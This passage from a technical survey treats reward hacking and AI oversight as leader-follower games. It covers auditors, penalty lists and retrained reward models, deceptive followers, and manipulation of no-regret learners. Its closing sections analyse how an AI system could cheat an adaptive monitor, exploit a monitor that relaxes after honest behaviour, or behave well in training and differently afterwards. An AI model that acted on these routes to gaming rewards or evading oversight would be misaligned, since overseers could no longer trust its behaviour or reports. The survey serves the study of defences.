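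| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising as the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the benchmark scores peaked higher and fell much less afterwards.

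GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also judged both benchmarks. Two other models rated the same counselling conversations, and their ratings also showed that the penalties helped, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's ratings. The counselling gain is therefore unlikely to be just a bias in GLM 5.2's judging, though GLM 5.2 also played the patients in those conversations. Baldo and colleagues don't report ratings from other models for the stories, or a run that used the finished list of penalties from the start. Such a run would show how much of the gain came from updating the list.

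### Why retraining on the discovered behaviours didn't work

The penalties also identify faults in the reward model, so an overseer might hope to repair it and return to ordinary training. Baldo and colleagues tried this in counselling by adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original set of roughly 30,000. In each new comparison, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the rejected reply triggered at least one.

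A policy trained on the new reward model still hacked it. MindEval scores rose and then fell while rewards kept climbing. When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the new reward model, it produced 15 penalties. They describe these as mostly different from the first set, but about six closely resemble old ones, such as those for asking several questions at once or restating the patient's words before asking anything. The retraining therefore seems to have left some of the targeted habits in place and allowed new ones. One new penalty was for curt replies such as "Night.", which suggests that training the reward model to penalize padding may have overcorrected.

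The way they chose the new comparisons may have contributed, because every preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. The new data therefore corrected that model's judgement on the listed habits but repeated it on everything else, including any undiscovered faults.

The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. This is unsurprising because a test set of ordinary replies contains few examples of what a policy does after heavy optimisation. Suppose a habit determines the outcome of 1% of test comparisons and the reward model gets all of these wrong. Fixing the fault would raise accuracy by only one percentage point, but leaving it could allow the habit to spread to most of the policy's replies.

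Test accuracy is just as uninformative when a repair succeeds. The reward model that Hong and colleagues updated stayed at about 89.7% accuracy on its benchmark while the updates prevented a collapse. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models to resist manipulated text before RLHF began. Their most heavily trained reward model predicted ordinary preferences slightly worse than the standard one. But policies trained on it drifted less from the reference model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers, by 46% to 39% with one KL penalty and by 47% to 43% with a smaller one. To find out whether a repair has worked, an overseer needs to train a policy against the repaired evaluator and judge the results with a separate measure.

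### Who is committed, and when

Each of these designs keeps part of the evaluator fixed while another part changes.

| Design | Fixed during policy training | Changes during policy training | Limit on the evaluator's speed | Outside measures of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, first stage | Reward model | Auditor | Updates mainly when fooled | None needed yet |
| Auditor, second stage | Reward model and auditor | Nothing | Frozen | Sycophancy benchmark, held-out code tests, GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges |
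| Dynalize | Reward model | List of penalties | One new penalty per five steps at most | Two benchmarks, with three judges for counselling |
| Music | Reward models and rules | Discriminator | Updates mainly when fooled | Harmony measure and musicians' ratings |

Beigi and colleagues' second stage is closest to the textbook Stackelberg game. The overseer uses the Hacker to estimate how a follower would respond to a complete rule for scoring answers, then commits to that rule. Researchers do something similar when they freeze a verifier in a prover-verifier game and attack it. But a later policy might find an exploit that the Hacker missed, and the frozen auditor can't learn about it.

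Dynalize can respond to such an exploit but does not predict it. It adds a penalty only after a habit has appeared in several answers, and the policy gets no credit for avoiding habits that would be penalized later. Neither side acts as a leader with foresight. The fixed reward model is the only long-term commitment, and the penalties limit the damage from its faults.

The music discriminator also reacts to what the policy has just done. But it learns from a fixed collection of songs, which commits the overseer to a standard that the policy can't change. The list of penalties has no comparable fixed standard, because its quality depends on the judgement of the model that writes it.

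### How much the evaluator's information matters

Beigi and colleagues most directly tested whether the evaluator's information has to be correct. They trained several auditors that differed in how they chose examples of exploits, then used each to train a policy.

| Examples of exploits | Detection score | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.58 | 49.2% | 39.6% |
| Hacker's answers without filtering | 0.74 | 40.3% | 27.9% |
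| Verified with the task's own measures | 0.80 | 37.2% | 19.8% |
| Standard filter | 0.82 | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The detection score is the chance that the auditor rates a genuine answer above an exploit, so guessing would score 0.5. More accurate examples produced better auditors and less hacking. More relevant examples also reduced hacking. In a separate comparison, an auditor trained only on sycophancy lowered code gaming from 61% to 48%, while one trained on code gaming lowered it to 20%.

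These results support the prediction that the information must be correct and concern the exploits in question, but not a strict "only if". Even the auditor trained on random examples, which was barely better than guessing, left less hacking than an ordinary KL penalty. The formula for the gated reward may explain this. An auditor that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would cut all rewards to a quarter when $\gamma=2$, which has the same effect as making the KL penalty four times as large. A poor auditor can therefore reduce hacking just by weakening optimisation. The good auditor did more than weaken optimisation, since helpfulness stayed almost as high as under standard RLHF.

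None of the three designs tests what happens when an evaluator keeps learning from wrong information. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues describes a closer case, URPO, which trains a single model to be both policy and evaluator. When the model learned only from its own rewards, it often failed to become a reliable evaluator, and it needed outside preference data. The survey concludes that without such data, a policy and evaluator can adapt to each other until the policy takes a shortcut and the evaluator rewards it.

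Correct information may not be enough either. Wolf and colleagues retrained their reward models on labels that were correct by definition, yet the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. In the music experiments, the discriminator's labels were always correct, because it was known whether each sequence came from a song or from the policy. But when Wu and colleagues removed the fixed rules, the policy learned to earn reward with sequences that weren't valid chords. This happened even though the discriminator had the information it needed to reject those sequences, since no real song contains them.

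## Strategic behaviour against a side that is learning

The methods described so far mostly assume that the follower responds sincerely. The leader watches what the follower does, infers its preferences, and chooses the best commitment against a follower with those preferences. A follower that understands this can respond as though it had different preferences. It may lose a little, but gain more from the commitment the leader then makes.

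### An attacker that hides what it wants

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a security game in which a defender has one guard to protect two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. If the guard is at the attacked target, both sides get 0.

If the guard covers A with probability $c$ and B otherwise, the attacker's average payoff is $3(1-c)$ at A and $c$ at B. These are equal at $c=3/4$, the rate a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs would choose. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks A. The attacker gets 3/4 and the defender −1/4.

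A defender who doesn't know the payoffs can learn about them by trying different rates and seeing which target the attacker chooses. Suppose the attacker always chooses the less protected target, as if both were worth 1. The defender concludes that they are and settles on $c=1/2$. The attacker then attacks A and gets 3/2, twice as much as before, while the defender gets −1/2. This choice doesn't reveal the deception, because an attacker who valued the targets equally would be indifferent between them at that rate.

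Splitting the guard's time equally is the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the highest worst-case payoff. A defender can work this out without any information about the attacker, so here it has learned nothing useful. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy gives every target some protection but none of them full protection, every optimal deception leads the defender to it.

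The example shows why. The defender can secure −1/2 by splitting the guard's time equally, whatever it believes about the attacker, so it will never choose a commitment under which it expects to do worse. The guard must therefore spend at least half its time at the target the defender expects the attacker to choose, and no attacker can get more than 3/2 from a target guarded that often.

The proof leaves out what both sides lose while the defender is learning, on the grounds that the final arrangement lasts much longer. It also assumes that the attacker acts out its false preferences for ever. The attacker loses nothing by doing so in this example, because A is also its true best response. In other games, it might have to keep passing up a better target to avoid discovery.

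### Committing to a rule for using what one learns

A defender who expects deception can commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. Suppose the defender knows that A is worth either 3 or 1 to the attacker, and announces this rule:

| Value of A that the attacker's behaviour implies | Guard's time at A | Target attacked | Payoff to an attacker who values A at 3 | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
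| 3 | 74% | A | 0.78 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 51% | B | 0.51 | −0.51 |

An attacker who claims to value the targets equally now has to attack B to be consistent with that claim, so an attacker who values A at 3 does better by being honest. The defender loses 0.01 against attackers who really do value the targets equally, but gains 0.24 against those who would have pretended to.

The rule has to work for every claim the attacker might make. Gan and colleagues also mention a blanket version, in which the defender reduces B's protection by one percentage point whatever it learns. This removes the incentive to claim equal values but creates a worse one, to act as if A were worth 99. The defender would then guard A 99% of the time and leave B open, so the attacker could attack B for a guaranteed payoff of 1, and the defender would get −1.

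Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the best rule for a finite list of possible attackers. They judge a rule by the defender's worst-case payoff as a share of what it would get against an honest attacker, after shifting all payoffs to be non-negative. In randomly generated games, ignoring deception usually reduced the defender's payoff only slightly. The loss was much larger when the list always included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. A deceiver can imitate only types on the list, and that type is the most useful one to imitate.

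Outside security games, the leader's problem is harder. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, prove that no efficient algorithm can approximate the leader's best rule in general unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They also note that deception can help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, a follower might pretend to like mutual cooperation so that the leader feels safe committing to it. Their example works only if the leader must commit to a single action, since a leader who could randomise would cooperate half the time and leave the follower no better off. If the follower tells a smaller lie and claims to be just barely willing to cooperate, the leader cooperates almost always, and both players get about −1 instead of −2.

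### How far deception can go

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that in any finite two-player game, a follower that pretends to have suitable payoffs can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, and no others. The follower acts as if it would respond to every commitment other than the one it wants in a way that hurts the leader. The hard part of the proof is finding payoffs that would make these responses rational, and the paper shows how to compute them efficiently.

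One of their examples amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The leader proposes how to split a prize of 1, and the follower can accept or take an outside option worth 0.1. A leader who knows that value keeps 0.9. If the follower acts as though its outside option were worth 0.99, the leader keeps only 0.01.

This follower has to know the leader's payoffs, but *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a follower can find its best deception without knowing them at the start. It tries out false payoffs and observes which commitments the leader makes, and the number of trials it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method requires the leader to treat each trial as a meeting with someone new, as an online shop might if one customer opened many accounts.

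The leader needn't be trying to infer the follower's payoffs at all. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024), the leader just learns from experience which of its own actions pays best. The payoffs in their example, with the leader's first, are:

| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays 2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

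The follower's sincere response is always X, so the leader learns to play action 1, and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower instead answers action 1 with Y, it loses 0.05 each time, but the leader learns that action 1 gives it only 0.1 and action 2 gives it 0.2. The leader settles on action 2, and the follower gets 1. In simulations of a game with five actions on each side, this kind of manipulation raised the follower's average payoff by about 0.22 when it knew both players' payoffs, and by about 0.3 in a test where it had to learn them from noisy rewards.

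A follower that sees no rewards but its own may still be able to manipulate the leader, because it sees what the leader does. It could answer 1 with Y for a while and notice that the leader moves to 2, much as Chen and colleagues' follower learns from the leader's commitments. Yu and Chen hold that such a follower can't manipulate the leader and should simply respond sincerely, which seems too strong.

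### Slow leaders and impatient followers

A follower that deceives the leader accepts a loss now for a gain later, so an impatient follower has less reason to deceive. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) models a follower that knows the leader's learning algorithm and plans ahead. The paper represents the follower's impatience with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The follower values a payoff one round from now at $\gamma$ times the same payoff now.

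Their remedy is for the leader to wait $D$ rounds before acting on anything it observes. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the most that today's response can gain the follower through the leader's later behaviour is

$$\gamma^D+\gamma^{D+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The follower will never give up more today than it can gain later by misleading the leader. If the leader waits long enough before reacting to the follower's responses, that gain is small and the responses are nearly sincere. The leader then needs a learning method that tolerates small errors in them.

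In Yu and Chen's example, an insincere response lowers the follower's payoff by 0.05. Suppose a single insincere response raised its payoff by 0.9 in every round after the delay. With $\gamma=0.9$, a delay of 50 rounds is enough to make the follower lose more from the deception than it gains. With $\gamma=0.99$, the delay has to be 746 rounds, and if the follower doesn't discount the future, no delay is long enough.

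Waiting increases losses because the leader acts on old information in the meantime. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce these losses by having the leader plan a batch of varied trials and learn from them together. In security games, the total loss is then roughly proportional to the number of targets times the sum of two terms, one that depends on the follower's patience and one that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. Repeated RLHF also works in batches, but for convenience rather than as a defence against strategic behaviour.

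### Playing against a no-regret learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a game in which one player, the learner, learns by a standard method and the other, the optimiser, plans around it. The paper compares how much the optimiser can earn over many rounds with $V$, its Stackelberg value.

Let $i_t$ be the learner's action in round $t$, and $r_{i,t}$ the payoff that action $i$ would have earned in that round. Two measures of how well the learner has done are

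$$\text{regret}=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r_{i,t}-r_{i_t,t}\bigr),\qquad\text{swap regret}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r_{\pi(i_t),t}-r_{i_t,t}\bigr).$$

Regret compares the learner's total with the total from playing the best single action in every round. Swap regret allows a separate replacement $\pi(i)$ for each action $i$, such as "whenever you drove, you should have cycled". A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. A no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret also shrinks to zero, which is a stronger guarantee.

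The optimiser can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to $V$ against a no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. It plays its Stackelberg strategy with a small change that makes the desired response strictly best. Any other response then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can't choose one very often. In the audit game, when the overseer audits 21% of tasks, each act of cheating lowers the system's payoff by 0.05 on average. If the system's regret after a million tasks is 1,000, it has cheated at most about 20,000 times, or on 2% of tasks, and the overseer's average payoff is at least −0.37. If regret grows with the square root of the number of tasks, this lower bound rises to −0.23 after 100 million tasks, close to the −0.21 that the overseer would get from a system that always complied.

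Deng and colleagues identify three situations in which the optimiser can't do better than $V$ in the long run:

- The payoffs of the two players always add up to the same constant. The learner's guarantee then limits the optimiser directly.
- The learner has no swap regret. Take all the rounds in which it chose a particular action. That action must have been nearly a best response to the optimiser's average behaviour in those rounds, so the optimiser's average there can't be much above $V$.
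- The learner has only two actions. In this case no regret implies no swap regret.

With three or more actions, the optimiser can sometimes beat $V$ if the learner is mean-based. Such a learner rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Formally, for some $\gamma$ that shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, it plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total is more than $\gamma T$ below another's. (This $\gamma$ is not the discount factor.) Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which makes each action's probability proportional to an exponential of its total payoff.

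The game that Deng and colleagues use to prove this has the following payoffs, with the optimiser's first and one small number fixed at 0.01:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. If it commits to Bottom less often, it can't average more than 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

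Over 1,000 rounds, the optimiser can instead play Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. Suppose the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far, and starts with Left. The totals are:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Left or Right |
| 999 | −494 | −1 | 0 | Right |

Middle is the best response to Bottom throughout the second half, but the learner doesn't play it because it did so badly in the first half. The optimiser earns 2 in each of about 495 rounds, which averages 0.99 per round over the whole game.

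The learner ends with a total of 0, the same as the best single column would have given it, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is about 495, because Middle would have given it 1 more in every round in which it chose Right.

### What the optimiser has to know and compute

Deng and colleagues assume that the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that the optimiser is no longer guaranteed to get close to $V$. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the optimiser uses, some no-regret learner can keep it from finding out enough about which game it is in, and in one of the games the optimiser's average payoff stays below $V$ by a fixed amount.

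Knowing how the learner updates can make up for not knowing its payoffs. Zhang and colleagues give two cases. In one, the learner has two actions and always shifts towards whichever would have done better in the last round, so the direction of each shift reveals its best response. In the other, the learner uses mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods, and the optimiser knows its step sizes and regularisation term. The optimiser plays each of its own actions many times, infers the learner's payoffs from how much the learner's strategy changes, and then commits to a slightly cautious version of its Stackelberg strategy.

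Even an optimiser with complete information may be unable to compute its best plan. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, even against a completely predictable mean-based learner, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of actions whose average payoff is within a certain fixed distance of the best sequence's, unless P = NP. Earlier work had shown this for multiplicative weights when the optimiser picks a single action each round. The new theorem covers a much wider class of learners and holds even if the optimiser can randomise.

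The theorem gives the learner only weak protection. It concerns the hardest games, in which the number of actions can grow with the number of rounds, and it rules out only reliably near-perfect plans. It leaves open how hard ordinary games are, and the optimiser in the three-column game needed only one well-timed switch. In zero-sum games the optimiser does not face this difficulty, because responding to the learner's current behaviour in each round is already nearly optimal.

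### The overseer as optimiser and as learner

During training, the overseer is well placed to be the optimiser because its developers chose the reward and wrote the update rule. This gives them knowledge that Zhang and colleagues' optimiser lacks or has to infer. The policy resembles a mean-based learner in that its best response under a KL penalty has the same exponential form as multiplicative weights. The resemblance is loose, because nobody has proved that large neural networks trained this way are no-regret learners.

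So in principle, an overseer might do better with a planned sequence of rewards than with any fixed reward. But these theorems are about the average payoff over the whole interaction, whereas an overseer mostly cares about the final policy. In the three-column game, the learner is about to discover Middle when play stops. An overseer would keep the benefit only if it froze the learner just before that discovery.

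The overseer becomes the learner when it adjusts its checks based on results. Suppose that in the audit game it eventually finds out its loss on every task, and audits more or less often depending on whether auditing or not auditing has led to smaller losses. If a system cheats on 9% of tasks, the overseer loses an average of 0.9 per task without audits and 1 with them, so a no-regret overseer will almost stop auditing.

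| | Audit rate | Cheating rate | Overseer's payoff | System's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer commits | 21% | 0% | −0.21 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 20% | 10% | −1 | 0 |
| Overseer learns, system plans | Near 0% | 9% | −0.9 | 0.09 |

The overseer has only two actions, so the system can't push its average above 0.1, its own Stackelberg value. Building trust and then betraying it does no better than steady cheating. If the system complies on 900 tasks, an overseer that follows the running totals will tolerate cheating on the next 100 before audits look worthwhile, so the system again averages 0.1. An overseer with more options, such as a low-effort partial check, might be exploitable as the three-column learner is. A no-swap-regret method would prevent that but still leave the system as leader, and the overseer does far better by committing to 21%.

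An overseer that doesn't know how much the system gains from cheating might find out by raising the audit rate until cheating stops. A system whose true gain is 1 could stop cheating as soon as the rate reached 6%, as if its gain were only 0.25. If it kept up this pretence, it would comply and earn 0. It would profit only if it started cheating again once the overseer had settled on 6%, which would earn it 0.70 per task. The theorems of Gan and colleagues and Birmpas and colleagues exclude this kind of reversal, so they are a better guide to a follower that keeps acting on false payoffs to get better terms than to a system that behaves well until the overseer stops learning.

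### What a trained system would need

An AI system would need something to gain beyond the current episode (a single attempt at a task, over which training adds up reward) to play like these followers and optimisers. It would also need a usable model of how its overseer updates, and it would have to keep up the same pretence in every episode the overseer learns from.

Ordinary gradient training leaves out the steering term, so it doesn't reward gains beyond the episode. A response that lowers the present reward becomes less likely, however much it would raise later rewards. In Yu and Chen's example, the deceptive answer lowers the present reward by 0.05. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, training would multiply the odds of the sincere answer by $e^5$, about 148. Training therefore tends to produce the sincere follower that the simpler theory assumes.

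The follower in these games keeps its aims while the leader learns, whereas AI training changes the policy itself. A policy that sacrificed reward to mislead its overseer would therefore probably lose that tendency before the overseer had learned the wrong lesson.

A model of the overseer is easier to obtain. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested already acted on documents describing their grader. But acting on a belief about what the current grader rewards is simpler than predicting how thousands of one's own answers will change the next grader.

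Keeping up the pretence is harder for a policy than for a poacher or a spammer. Training runs many episodes at once, usually with no shared memory. Each copy of the model would have to independently choose the same false preferences and act on them despite the randomness in its sampling. Copies with the same parameters might reason their way to the same choice, but none of the theorems covers a player made up of parts that can't communicate. The experiments all used small simulated games, so they provide little evidence about such a player either.

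Gradient training gives weaker protection in one situation, when the overseer's checks adapt during a long episode. If a monitor relaxes after 900 honest actions and the agent can then cheat on 100 more, ordinary training would favour that sequence over honest work throughout, because all the rewards belong to the same episode. The policy wouldn't need any concern for the future or any theory of its overseer.

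Deception need not reduce the deceiver's reward. The attacker in the security game could hit A without revealing its true preferences, because A was a best response for both its true and its pretended preferences. A system that already had aims of its own might likewise earn full reward in training by doing exactly what the overseer wanted, then act differently once training was over. Gradient training wouldn't give it a reason to adopt this plan, but wouldn't penalise the plan either, because the system would score as well as a sincere one on every training input.
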